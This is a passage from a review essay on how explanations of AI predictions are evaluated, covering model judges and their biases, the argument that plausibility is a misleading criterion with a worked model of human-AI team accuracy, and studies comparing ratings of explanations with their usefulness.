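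Ten versions is a small sample, and all of them used BERT, a language model much older and smaller than current ones. The paper's appendix gives a formula for the IOU-based score that is algebraically identical to token F1, but the reported values of the two scores differ. The researchers presumably used the thresholded score described in the main text.

### Comparing free text with a reference explanation

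For free-text explanations, the equivalent of overlap is similarity to a reference explanation written by a person. BLEU and ROUGE, two scores first developed for machine translation and summarisation, count the words and short phrases that two texts share.

Word overlap is a poor measure of whether two explanations mean the same thing. If the reference is "the savings raised the applicant's score", an explanation that replaces "raised" with "lowered" matches five of the six words but says the opposite. A correct paraphrase might share almost no words with the reference. Newer measures compare numerical representations of the texts' meaning, which helps with paraphrases, but they still depend on the reference being a good explanation. A model that copied CoS-E's garbled explanation for the question about job applications would get full marks and outscore a model that gave a clear explanation.

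In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used model judges instead of BLEU and ROUGE, citing earlier evidence that these two metrics correlate poorly with human judgments of open-ended writing.

### Scoring by a model judge

Their method, G-Eval, starts from a criterion such as coherence. The judge lists steps for assessing it, applies them to the explanation and gives a mark from 1 to 5. The final score averages the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge gives a 3 a probability of 0.1, a 4 a probability of 0.5 and a 5 a probability of 0.4, the score is 0.3 + 2.0 + 2.0 = 4.3. This allows finer distinctions than whole marks. Lukassen and colleagues report that G-Eval's scores had a rank correlation of 0.514 with human judgments in earlier work, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

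The explanations in their study concerned forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. Four forecasting models each made predictions for three weeks. Three language models then explained the forecasts in plain words, in response to eight styles of prompt. Some prompts included feature scores from SHAP or LIME, a similar method. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 judged the resulting 660 explanations on four criteria.

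The scores were high. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), the team's follow-up on whether such explanations help with tasks, summarises them as 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5. The tables in the original study show a slightly wider range. DeepSeek-R1's explanations averaged 4.66, GPT-4o's 4.29 and those of Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, 3.90. Averages for single criteria ranged from 3.39 to 4.78.

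The scores hardly depended on whether the language model had any information about how the forecast came about:

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Relevance to lay users | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 |
| LIME scores | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Neither | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 |

Only the difference in relevance to experts was statistically significant. Without SHAP or LIME, the language model was given the forecast, the inputs and the forecaster's usual error, but not which inputs had mattered. It could only guess, for instance that high use last week had pushed the forecast up. For accuracy, the judges were told to check statements against the information in the prompt and not to penalise missing information. A reasonable guess could therefore score almost as well as an explanation based on evidence about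 the forecaster.

The coefficients of SARIMAX, a classical statistical model, show directly how it makes a forecast, and the language models received them in full. Yet the explanations of its forecasts averaged 4.10, while those for the three other forecasters, without SHAP or LIME, averaged between 4.16 and 4.39. The judges rated the SARIMAX explanations as less helpful and less relevant to lay users. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that statistical coefficients may be harder for language models to put into plain words. If so, the scores reflected how easy an explanation was to follow more than how much information the language model had about the forecast.

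No people rated these explanations. For two of the criteria, the prompt told the language-model judge that it was a non-technical user. All 660 explanations concern the same three weeks in one household, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

### Known biases of model judges

Researchers have found several biases in model judges. A judge may favor an answer because of where it appears in a list, often first or last (position bias), or because it is longer (verbosity bias). It may also favor text from its own family of models (self-preference bias).

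The usual precautions are to shuffle the order of the explanations, limit their length and use judges from different model families. Lukassen and colleagues limited explanations to 200 words and averaged the scores of their two judges. Averaging makes the comparison between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 fairer, because each had one judge from its own family. Llama-3-8B had none, so the judges' self-preference could explain some of its lower score, although it was also by far the smallest of the three models.

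A plausible explanation can also bias a judge's verdict on the answer it accompanies. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that judge answers to questions about images. When researchers kept each answer the same and changed only the explanation, the judges' verdicts shifted. The researchers call this "plausibility capture". The effect's size varied between judges and datasets.

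### Agreement between model judges and people

*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of replacing the participants in a user study with language models. It repeated an experiment by Celar and Byrne about an app that predicted whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. Some explanations gave the cause of a prediction, and others described what would have changed it. Participants rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted the app's output for new cases and said how confident they were.

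The original study drew nine statistical conclusions. Of the seven language models tested, the best two, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, reproduced six of them. All seven did best on the prediction task and worst on confidence. Size did not reliably help, since the smaller of two Llama models matched people better than the larger. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues caution that the original study may have been in the models' training data. All seven models are now well out of date.

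More recent results are mixed. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, compared GPT-4o and a Mistral model with people as judges of explanations of how a program classified iris flowers. They concluded that the models could rate explanations effectively but weren't yet ready to replace people.

*From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compared model judges with 12 people on 24 explanations of software failures. The judges and the people agreed closely on whether an explanation identified the cause and suggested what to do, but less on whether it was brief enough. The people also disagreed with each other about brevity, so the judges had no human consensus to match.

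Agreement was much weaker in law. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), model judges assessed highlights meant to explain predicted outcomes of cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Their agreement with a legal expert was at best fair, with a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This estimate is unreliable because it is based on only 30 documents. The models also often disagreed with each other about the same document.

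These studies use people as the standard, but people can also miss errors. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) instead used an exact check on explanations of why a system had denied people's requests. It calculated whether changing the facts named in an explanation, and no others, would reverse the denial. Each denial had several reasons, so an explanation could name a real one and still be bad advice, because fixing that problem alone would not get the request approved.

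Three model judges each rated 2,800 explanations. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5. These ratings barely separated valid explanations from invalid ones. The chance that a judge rated a randomly chosen valid explanation above a randomly chosen invalid one, counting ties as half, was between 0.56 and 0.62, where guessing would give 0.5.

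The same judges also rated whether acting on the explanation would work. On that question, GPT-6 Luna reached 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B only 0.67. A strong judge can therefore give useful ratings of the outcome. But all three judges had been about equally lenient on correctness, and only the exact check showed which to trust on the outcome.

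## The theoretical argument about plausibility and team accuracy

An explanation for a wrong answer can rate highly whether plausibility is measured with human raters, overlap scores or model judges. In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Weina Jin, Xiaoxiao Li and Ghassan Hamarneh argue that researchers should therefore stop using plausibility to evaluate or improve explanation methods. They say one purpose of explanations is to help people notice when an AI is wrong, and a method that makes every answer look reasonable defeats that purpose.

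They illustrate this with an AI that gives doctors the right answer 90% of the time. Suppose a more plausible explanation method leads the doctors to accept the AI's answer in an extra 5% of cases. If the method improves the look of wrong answers as much as right ones, a tenth of the extra acceptances will be mistakes, so doctors will accept a wrong answer in a further 0.5% of cases.

The example includes only the harm from persuasion. Among 1,000 patients, the doctor would accept 50 more of the AI's answers, and 45 of those would be right. A doctor who is right 80% of the time would have diagnosed only 40 of those 50 patients correctly alone, so five more patients would get a correct diagnosis. Whether persuasion helps overall depends on how accurate the doctor and the AI are and on which answers the doctor accepts.

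### Eight reasons for using plausibility

The May 2025 version of the paper lists eight reasons people give for using plausibility, up from six in 2024, and answers each one. It also counts 62 papers in Nauta and colleagues' review that used plausibility, down from 68.

Jin and colleagues argue that explanations should act as a check on the AI, like a peer reviewer, an opposition party or a red team, which is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. They therefore object to judging an AI's explanations by how reasonable they sound, though this seems natural because people judge each other's explanations that way. If a company rewarded its red team for making the system look safe, the team would soon stop reporting weaknesses.

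Many benchmarks treat human explanations as the ground truth, the correct answers a program should reproduce. Jin and colleagues reject this too. They argue that an explanation method should describe how the model reached its answer, so the ground truth is whatever happened inside the model, which may or may not match how a person would have solved the same problem.

*Causality in Explainable AI*, from CHAI, a British research hub on healthcare AI, gives the example of a model that identifies a type of brain cancer from scans, and a tool that highlights the region the model used. On one scan, the highlight largely coincides with the tumour. On another, the model is also right, but the highlight shows that it used the patient's eyeball. Scoring explanations by their overlap with a doctor's marks would penalise the second one, just as the highlighted word "sequel" was penalised.

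Jin and colleagues argue that a model trained on data labelled by people never captures all human knowledge, which is one reason it makes mistakes. This is their answer to the objection that such training makes human knowledge at least an indirect ground truth. They add that predicting what a person would say about a case is a different task from explaining what the model did. A language model may predict what people would say very well and still be poor at explaining what the model did.

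The third reason is that plausible explanations are a sign of good predictions. This is often true of people, because their stated reasons usually have something to do with their decisions. For an AI, researchers have to establish that connection. Jin and colleagues call a plausible explanation for a wrong answer "misleading" and argue that choosing methods by plausibility produces more of these explanations.

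They also describe plausible reasons for a wrong conclusion as logically invalid, which goes too far. In a valid deductive argument, true premises guarantee a true conclusion, but medical evidence only makes a diagnosis more or less likely. If the AI in the pneumonia case had really relied on the signs it cited, it would still have been wrong. Its explanation would have been faithful but misleading in their sense, and no method could have made it look worse without misdescribing the model.

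A plausible explanation may also suggest that the model has learned to use the same evidence as people. Jin and colleagues accept this inference when researchers improve the model and keep the same explanation method. If the explanations for a husky classifier highlight the snow before retraining and the animal afterward, the classifier has probably improved. But if researchers keep the same classifier and try other explanation methods until one highlights the animal, the classifier still relies on the snow.

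Jin and colleagues also dispute the claim that plausible explanations make a model more transparent. They argue that transparency depends on faithfulness, which for any given explanation is independent of plausibility. But the two may be correlated across many explanations. If a model mostly uses the same evidence as people, its faithful explanations will tend to be plausible.

Jin and colleagues accept that a plausible explanation makes people more willing to trust a particular answer, but they reject the hope that such explanations build trust in the system. They draw on a theory that lasting trust depends on being able to predict the other party's behavior. Users who accept convincing explanations and later discover that many of the answers were wrong will trust the system less, while those who learn from the explanations which answers to doubt may come to trust it more.

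Jin and colleagues partly agree that plausible explanations may also be easier to understand. In their example, a program distinguishes bees from flies in photographs. Highlighting features that people would use makes its answer easy to follow, while highlighting meaningless patches does not. Adding words that describe the highlighted features also helps, even when the plausibility score is low. They conclude that plausible features are sufficient for understanding but not necessary, and that raising a plausibility score from 0.1 to 0.4 may not help if the explanation remains ambiguous.

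The last reason is that plausible explanations make a person and an AI more accurate together. Jin and colleagues answer it with two theorems.

### The theorems and a simple model

The argument is about a person who sees an AI's answer and explanation, then either accepts the answer or rejects it and answers from their own knowledge.

The first theorem states that if plausibility is independent of whether the AI is right, the team cannot be more accurate than the better of its two members. The second theorem gives conditions under which the team can be more accurate than both. It assumes that people are at least as likely to accept an answer when its explanation is more plausible.

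A simple model shows where both results come from. Suppose the AI is right with probability a and the person alone is right with probability h, independently of the AI. The person accepts right advice with probability t and wrong advice with probability f. There are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | Chance that the final answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right and the person accepts | a·t | 1 |
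| The AI is wrong and the person accepts | (1 − a)·f | 0 |
| The AI is right and the person rejects | a(1 − t) | h |
| The AI is wrong and the person rejects | (1 − a)(1 − f) | h |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

team accuracy = a·t + a(1 − t)h + (1 − a)(1 − f)h.

If the person accepts right and wrong advice equally often, then t = f and the formula simplifies to t·a + (1 − t)·h. This is a weighted average of the AI's accuracy and the person's, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. If acceptance depends only on plausibility, and plausibility is unrelated to correctness, then t = f, which gives the first theorem.

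Now let the AI be right 80% of the time and the person 70%.

| Right advice accepted (t) | Wrong advice accepted (f) | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 79.0% |
| 95% | 50% | 85.8% |
| 99% | 80% | 82.6% |

In the first row, the team does worse than the AI alone. In the second, the person often recognises wrong advice, and the team does better than either the person or the AI alone. In the third, which changes the second case, more persuasive explanations make the person accept more advice, both right and wrong. The team still beats the AI, but by a smaller margin.

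Out of 1,000 cases, the AI gets 200 wrong. In the second row, the person rejects the AI's answer in 100 of these cases and answers 70 of them correctly. They also reject 40 of the AI's 800 right answers and get 12 of those cases wrong, so the team has 58 more right answers than the AI. In the third row, the person corrects only 28 of the AI's mistakes and replaces two or three right answers with wrong ones, so the gain falls to about 26.

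The team beats a more accurate AI whenever the person repairs more answers than they spoil:

(1 − a)(1 − f)h > a(1 − t)(1 − h).

Rearranging this gives t > r·f + (1 − r), where r = h(1 − a) / [a(1 − h)]. This is the second theorem's condition when the AI is more accurate than the person. If the person is at least as accurate as the AI, the team has to beat the person's accuracy instead, and the condition is t > r·f. The paper uses different symbols, with m for the AI's accuracy, t for the team's, and E[fʳ] and E[fʷ] for the rates at which people accept right and wrong advice.

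In the example, r is about 0.58. For the team to beat the AI, a person who accepts half of the wrong advice must accept more than 71% of the right advice, and a person who accepts 90% of the wrong advice must accept more than 94%.

This becomes harder as the AI improves. When the AI is right 80% of the time and the person 70%, the person has to reject wrong advice about 1.7 times as often as right advice. If the AI's accuracy rises to 95%, the person has to reject wrong advice more than eight times as often.

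Under Jin and colleagues' formula, the room for complementary performance depends heavily on the level of the two accuracies, although they state that only the difference between them matters. With accuracies of 70% and 80%, about 29% of all possible combinations of t and f satisfy the condition. With 89% and 99%, which are also ten points apart, only about 4% do, because a nearly perfect AI leaves very few mistakes to repair.

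In the 80% and 70% example, the formula implies that each percentage-point rise in acceptance of right advice adds 0.24 points to team accuracy, and each one-point rise in acceptance of wrong advice subtracts 0.14. A persuasive explanation that raises both rates equally would therefore help. Persuasion lowered accuracy in the table because acceptance of right advice rose by only 4 points while acceptance of wrong advice rose by 30. A similar pattern is likely when people already accept nearly all the right advice, because only their acceptance of wrong advice has much room to rise.

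### Where the model breaks down

The simple model shares most of its assumptions with the paper. In both, a person who rejects the AI's answer is right with probability h, whether or not the AI was right. Both also leave out any effect of the explanation on the person's own answer. For example, a doctor might reject the AI's diagnosis but notice, because of the explanation, a shadow they had missed. The explanation could also leave the doctor with a wrong idea.

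The main difference is that the simple model takes the two acceptance rates as given, whatever their cause, while in the theorems, people's acceptance depends on plausibility.

People and AI systems often find the same cases hard. Suppose the person is still right 70% of the time overall, but only 40% of the time when the AI is wrong. With t at 95% and f at 50%, team accuracy falls from 85.8% to 83.1%, because the person often replaces a rejected wrong answer with another wrong one.

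The assumption can also make the team look worse than it is. Suppose a doctor recognises the disease in half of their patients and is always right about those. For the other half they are right only 40% of the time, which gives 70% overall. The AI is right 80% of the time in both halves. The doctor uses their own diagnosis when they recognise the disease and accepts the AI's answer otherwise.

This team is right 90% of the time, although the doctor accepts half of the right advice and half of the wrong advice. The formula gives 75% because it assumes that the doctor is right in 70% of the cases where they reject the AI's advice, but in this example they are right in all of them.

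Plausibility could produce the same pattern. Doctors may find explanations more convincing for diseases they know little about, and so accept the AI's answer mostly where they need help. Plausibility would then be unrelated to whether the AI is right, yet the team would be more accurate than either the doctor or the AI alone. The first theorem must therefore also assume that plausibility is unrelated to whether the person would have been right. The paper's calculations make this assumption by using h for every rejected answer.

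Jin and colleagues also claim that a team can never achieve complementary performance with an AI that gives only its answer. They reason that without any information about how the AI decided, people cannot accept right answers more often than wrong ones. But people can use their own knowledge to do this. A doctor doesn't need an explanation to reject an AI's diagnosis of appendicitis in a patient who has had their appendix removed. If a doctor used such knowledge to accept 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, the team in the example would reach 83.2%.

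Participants in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* achieved complementary performance with an AI, and explanations did not increase it. This suggests that people can get much of the benefit without explanations, though it doesn't strictly refute the claim, which covers only an AI that gives no information beyond its answer. The explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong, which is the effect that worries Jin and colleagues.

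Their conclusion also doesn't apply when plausibility tracks correctness, as the second theorem allows. This can happen when a model's mistakes come from bad evidence and its explanations are faithful. If a program labels a sarcastic film review positive and highlights the word "brilliant", the reader can see what went wrong. Plausibility is less likely to track correctness when good evidence happens to point to the wrong answer, or when the system can generate a convincing case for any answer, like the language model that generated arguments for opposite verdicts on David Silva's throw-in.

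### The data on plausibility and trust

To test whether plausible explanations increase trust, Jin and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study of 35 neurosurgeons. Each was asked to classify the brain tumours on 25 scans as high or low grade. They gave a first judgment, saw the AI's answer with a heat map and then made a final decision. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgment.

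Across the 744 decisions analyzed, the surgeons had given the heat map an average plausibility rating of 6.45 when their final decision agreed with the AI and 3.82 when it disagreed. Jin and colleagues compared ratings above 5 with lower ones, adjusting for how difficult each scan was, and estimated that plausible heat maps raised agreement with the AI from 77% to 94%.

The association is clear, but the causal claim is less secure. A surgeon who already agreed with the AI may have rated its heat map more generously for that reason, and adjusting for the difficulty of the scan doesn't remove this effect. A more informative analysis would use the surgeons' first judgments to select only the scans where they initially disagreed with the AI, then test whether a plausible heat map made them more likely to change their mind.

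Jin and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is a weak measure of acceptance, because a surgeon who agrees with the AI may have reached the same answer alone. They chose this dataset because they could find no other public one that recorded both plausibility and behaviour. The study procedure also differs from the one in their theorems, where people see the AI's answer first and work out their own only if they reject it.

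In a second analysis, the researchers tested whether choosing methods by plausibility increases the number of misleading explanations. They used five tumour-grading models, with an average accuracy of about 89%, and 16 methods for producing heat maps. A heat map's plausibility was the share of its important features that fell within the tumour outline people had drawn. The researchers counted an explanation as misleading if its plausibility was more than 0.75 higher than the probability the model gave to the correct grade.

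Methods with higher average plausibility produced more misleading explanations (rank correlation 0.84). This follows almost automatically from the definition. All 16 methods explained the same predictions, so a method that puts more of its highlights inside the tumour will usually have more explanations above the threshold. The result would hold even if the method improved explanations for right answers much more than for wrong ones, and team accuracy depends on that difference.

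No people took part in this analysis, so it can't show that anyone was misled. The methods also differed in faithfulness. Jin and colleagues saw the same tendency among five methods with similar faithfulness scores, but five are too few for a statistical test.

They also simulated teams answering 2,000 questions at a time. When explanations for right answers were more plausible on average, teams achieved complementary performance in the conditions that the second theorem predicts, but no team did when plausibility was unrelated to correctness. Because the simulated people followed the theorems' rules, the simulation checks the algebra but does not test how real people behave.

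### The case for plausibility

An explanation can't help anyone who doesn't understand it or refuses to use it. This is the best argument for plausibility, and some frameworks incorporate it. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* makes plausibility a precondition of intelligibility. Rizzo and colleagues don't go as far. They hold that an explanation consists of evidence from the model and a person's interpretation of that evidence, and they list plausibility beside faithfulness as a property of explanations.

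The simple model supports part of this defence. In the example, a person who ignores the AI is right 70% of the time. If plausible explanations persuade them to accept 90% of its advice, right or wrong, their accuracy rises to 79%. Accepting all of it would raise their accuracy slightly more.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) considers high-risk decisions where an AI outperforms people but the rules require human judgment. A team that only matches the AI's accuracy would be a good result there, and explanations can help because they tend to make people trust the AI's recommendations.

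Jin and colleagues object that the person then contributes nothing to accuracy and loses the ability to question the AI's decisions. They reject trading ethics against performance, comparing ethics to a car's brake and performance to its engine. Their objection is strong if the rules require a person to be there to catch the AI's mistakes, since someone who accepts everything will catch none. It is weaker if the realistic alternative is a less accurate person working without the AI.

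Explanations have to be intelligible to be useful, but people don't have to agree with them, as the husky classifier's highlighted snow illustrates. The same goes for explanations that teach people something new. *In Search of Verifiability* suggests that people could learn patterns from a model that outperforms them. A pattern that experts don't yet know may well seem implausible at first.

As in the 2024 version, Jin and colleagues allow plausibility as an intermediate measure, provided that researchers first test faithfulness and then examine how plausibility relates to the quality of the AI's predictions. Developers could even try to make an explanation method produce more plausible explanations for right answers than for wrong ones.

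They suggest that a team can achieve complementary performance only if average plausibility is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This is a sensible first check, but averages can mislead. Suppose a person accepts any answer whose explanation they rate at 5 or more out of 10. If every right answer gets a 5, half the wrong answers get a 10 and the other half get a 1, the wrong answers have the higher average (5.5 against 5). Yet the person accepts all the right answers and only half the wrong ones, which would give the team in the example an accuracy of 87%.

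Researchers therefore need to know which answers people accept as well as how they rate the explanations, and they need ratings for both right and wrong answers. Wiegreffe and colleagues' study doesn't allow this comparison because they asked GPT-3 to explain only the correct answers.

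## Studies that measure ratings and usefulness together

Few studies both collect ratings of explanations and measure how well users perform with them. The ratings vary across these studies, and some measure trust or satisfaction, which are related to plausibility but not the same. The users also vary, and in two of the studies the user is a program.

### Advice about food

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of 24 plates of food and asked whether fat made up more than a given share of each plate's nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer and was right 75% of the time. It explained its recommendations either by showing photographs of four plates it had classed as similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. When it mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue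 sauce, the example photographs revealed the mistake.

Of the 102 participants, 65 saw both types of explanation, each for half of the plates.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Participants who preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Participants who found this AI more helpful | 32% | 68% |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
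| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Participants preferred the ingredient lists but caught fewer of the AI's mistakes when using them, so a designer who relied on their ratings would have chosen the less helpful explanation.

That choice would have done little harm in this experiment. Because the AI was usually right, overall accuracy works out to about 74% with the similar plates and 73% with the lists, and the researchers found no significant difference. Each person saw only about three wrong recommendations with each type of explanation. The result matters most where mistakes have serious consequences.

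Ratings and accuracy were both higher with explanations than without them. Another 19 participants, who received recommendations without explanations, answered 68% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for those who had explanations. The group with explanations also trusted the AI more (3.56 against 3.17) and found it more helpful (3.78 against 3.26), but they would have answered just as many questions correctly by accepting every recommendation.

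Buçinca and colleagues also ran a version in which 183 other people had to predict the AI's answer. The researchers told them the true fat content so they could focus on how the AI worked. These participants predicted equally well with both types of explanation (64%), but 62% preferred the AI that showed similar plates. So preferences between the same explanations reversed when the task changed. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

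The researchers suspect the difference comes from effort. People can't predict an AI's answer without studying its explanation, but they can make a decision while barely looking at it. In a small follow-up, 11 people made the food decisions while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention, and eight of them preferred the similar plates. Raters who only read explanations do neither task, so their preferences may not match those of people making decisions.

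### Learning from real and placebo explanations

Participants may also give an explanation a good rating just because they like having one. Researchers can test for this with a placebo, an explanation that contains no useful information. Ellen Langer and colleagues introduced the idea in psychology in 1978, when they found that people would accept an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience.

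Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, used placebo explanations in an experiment on learning chess tactics. Online workers practised on up to ten puzzles and then tried five more without help. When someone made a wrong move during practice, the program showed the right one. One group saw only the right move. A second group also saw a placebo, such as "This move is the most advantageous". For the same move, a third group saw "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", which the researchers call an actionable explanation because it gives information the learner can use again.

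Test scores were higher when people solved a puzzle quickly and in few moves. The average was 0.129 with actionable explanations, 0.102 with placebo explanations and 0.110 with none. Someone who made only the two correct moves would score 0.129 by taking 30 seconds and 0.102 by taking 48. The actionable group scored significantly higher than the placebo group, but not significantly higher than the group without explanations.

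Participants then rated their satisfaction with the practice and with the AI. Those with explanations also rated how much the explanations had helped, which the researchers call explanatory power. None of these ratings differed significantly between groups, but with only about 30 people in each group, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference. For the performance result, the researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts because people had not finished, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. If the explanations affected who gave up, the remaining attempts aren't a fair comparison.

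In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), Shymanski, Brue and Sen used the same design with 189 people and a different task. Participants chose the age at which hypothetical people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the most money over their lives. For someone who should wait until 70, the placebo explanation was that claiming at 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run. The actionable explanation was that the person would live long, so it was worth waiting for higher monthly payments.

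In the test, the actionable group missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, the placebo group by 3.05 and the group without explanations by 2.87. Again, only the difference between the actionable and placebo groups was significant, but the actionable group earned significantly larger accuracy bonuses than either of the others.

According to the abstract, participants found placebo and actionable explanations equally satisfying. This is true of their satisfaction with the AI, measured with statements such as "I enjoyed the AI agent", though the researchers could only just rule out a difference of more than half a point on the seven-point scale (p = 0.048). For explanatory power, they could neither establish a difference nor rule one out, and the estimate favoured the actionable explanations. Asking people what they have learned may detect a useless explanation better than asking whether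 they enjoyed the AI.

People who did better on the test tended to give higher ratings. The correlation with test error was −0.39 for satisfaction with the practice and −0.32 for explanatory power, but only −0.07 for satisfaction with the AI. This is some evidence that ratings reflect usefulness. However, participants had seen their error and bonus after every test answer, so those who knew they had done well may have credited the explanations. People who rate explanations without using them don't get this feedback.

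The experiments by Shymanski and colleagues show that satisfaction can fail to distinguish an explanation that teaches something from one that doesn't. They don't show that people will welcome any explanation, because neither experiment supported the researchers' expectation that people would be more satisfied with a placebo than with no explanation. In both experiments, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves and pretended that they came from an AI, so the results are about the method of evaluation, not the quality of AI-generated text.

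### Explanations as help with answering questions

Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, tested explanations written by language models. People answered a question, read a model's explanation and answered again. The questions were yes/no questions that require several facts, from StrategyQA, and multiple-choice science questions, from OBQA. Five people answered each question, and the researchers used the majority answer. The explanations came from an early version of GPT-3 and two versions of T5, a smaller language model from Google, all of which are now far out of date.

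| Category | Majority answer before and after the explanation | StrategyQA | OBQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | Wrong, then right | 17.8% | 15.3% |
| Not useful | Wrong afterwards | 35.0% | 54.9% |
| Unsure | Right both times | 47.2% | 29.9% |

Few of the explanations corrected a wrong answer. But the "not useful" category combines cases where people stayed wrong with cases where they switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Without separate figures, it's impossible to tell whether the explanations raised or lowered accuracy overall. On StrategyQA, for example, the majority was right in 65% of cases after reading the explanation, but could have been right in anywhere from 47% to 82% before reading it. The experiment as described also had no group that answered twice without an explanation, so some of the corrections may have come from reconsidering the question rather than from the explanation.

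For StrategyQA, the researchers also had people judge eight properties of the explanations, such as whether they were grammatical, true, concise and informative. No single property or pair predicted usefulness, but six of the eight together did. The reported effect (0.139 in log-odds) would mean that the odds of an explanation being useful were only about 15% higher.

One of the two properties that did not help was how well the explanation supported the model's answer, which is close to Jacovi and Goldberg's later definition of plausibility. The result makes sense because the models got between 33% and 43% of the StrategyQA questions wrong, and a convincing case for a wrong answer misleads people. For example, one question asked whether the rappers 50 Cent and Jeffrey Atkins get along. The correct answer is no, but a model wrote that Atkins had recorded with 50 Cent and was known as a good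 friend.

An explanation can also be false and still help. One question was whether the gangster Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, a Black American cultural movement of the early twentieth century. The model's explanation dated the start of the movement to the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, and Capone's birth to 1888. A rater who checked the facts would have rejected the explanation, but it still led people to switch from the wrong answer to the right one, because they could see that the works would have existed in Capone's lifetime.

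The model's accuracy was no better a guide to whether its explanations were useful. T5-Large answered more StrategyQA questions correctly than GPT-3 (67% against 60%), but only 15% of its explanations were useful and 44% were not, compared with 20% and 26% for GPT-3. Joshi and colleagues had more success with a score based on whether an explanation helps a language model answer related questions, rather than on how the explanation appears. Training a model to write explanations that did well on this score brought small gains. The share of useful explanations rose by 2% and the share of misleading ones fell by 4%.

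Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, also tested whether explanations help a user answer questions, but the user was a program. They trained two versions of GPT-2, an early language model, to write explanations for the CommonsenseQA and SNLI datasets. One only wrote explanations, while the other also answered the questions. A classifier based on BERT then read each question with an explanation and chose an answer.

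Three of the researchers rated explanations for 200 examples from each dataset on five yes/no questions, including whether the explanation gave a valid line of reasoning.

| Source of the explanation | CommonsenseQA: rated valid | CommonsenseQA: classifier accuracy | SNLI: rated valid | SNLI: classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | – | 33.8% | – | 89.8% |
| Model that only explained | 28.5% | 46.0% | 67.0% | 86.6% |
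| Model that answered and explained | 10.7% | 46.8% | 68.8% | 86.3% |
| People | 49.0% | 94.5% | 77.2% | 99.3% |

On CommonsenseQA, raters judged the first model's explanations valid nearly three times as often as the second's, but the classifier did equally well with both. Kunz and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the second model's made-up statements sometimes contained useful clues. One question asked how an archaeologist felt on seeing artefacts he knew were fake, and the classifier had to reject the option "painful memories". The first model sensibly explained that painful memories are not a feeling. The second produced a sentence about people who fear being embarrassed. This is worthless as an explanation, but the word "embarrassed" might have pointed the classifier towards a better answer.

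The human-written explanations had the highest validity ratings and produced the highest accuracy, so here ratings and usefulness agreed. This agreement is less impressive because the writers knew the correct answers and often gave them away. In SNLI, earlier researchers had found that a classifier could get about 97% of the answers right from the human explanations alone.

The classifier also needed training on flawed explanations. The accuracies in the table for the two models come from classifiers trained on generated explanations. Classifiers trained only on human-written ones did much worse on CommonsenseQA, with accuracies of 25.3% and 23.1%, below the result with no explanation. An explanation's usefulness therefore depended partly on which flaws its user had learned to ignore. BERT is so unlike a human reader that the study is weak evidence of whether ratings predict usefulness to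 people, but it shows that explanations with very different ratings can be equally useful to a user.

### Highly rated explanations of energy forecasts

Lukassen and colleagues tested whether their explanations of a household's electricity forecasts, which model judges had rated highly, would help with tasks. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each explained one forecasting model's predictions for 60 weeks. The same two language models then stood in for users with little background in statistics. They made 2,730 judgements across five experiments and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The table compares their accuracy with and without the explanations. They had the forecast's inputs and SHAP scores in both cases.

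| Task | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Judge how large the forecast's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| 2. The same task, with a placebo group (45.8%) | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| 3. Predict how changed inputs would affect the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| 4. Judge the error for a new week after studying five earlier ones | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| 5a. Judge whether a forecast is reliable: normal inputs | 95.0% | 98.3% |
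| 5b. Judge whether a forecast is reliable: altered inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% |

In the fourth task, the explanations accompanied only the five earlier weeks. Only the last difference in the table is significant, and it is a harmful effect.

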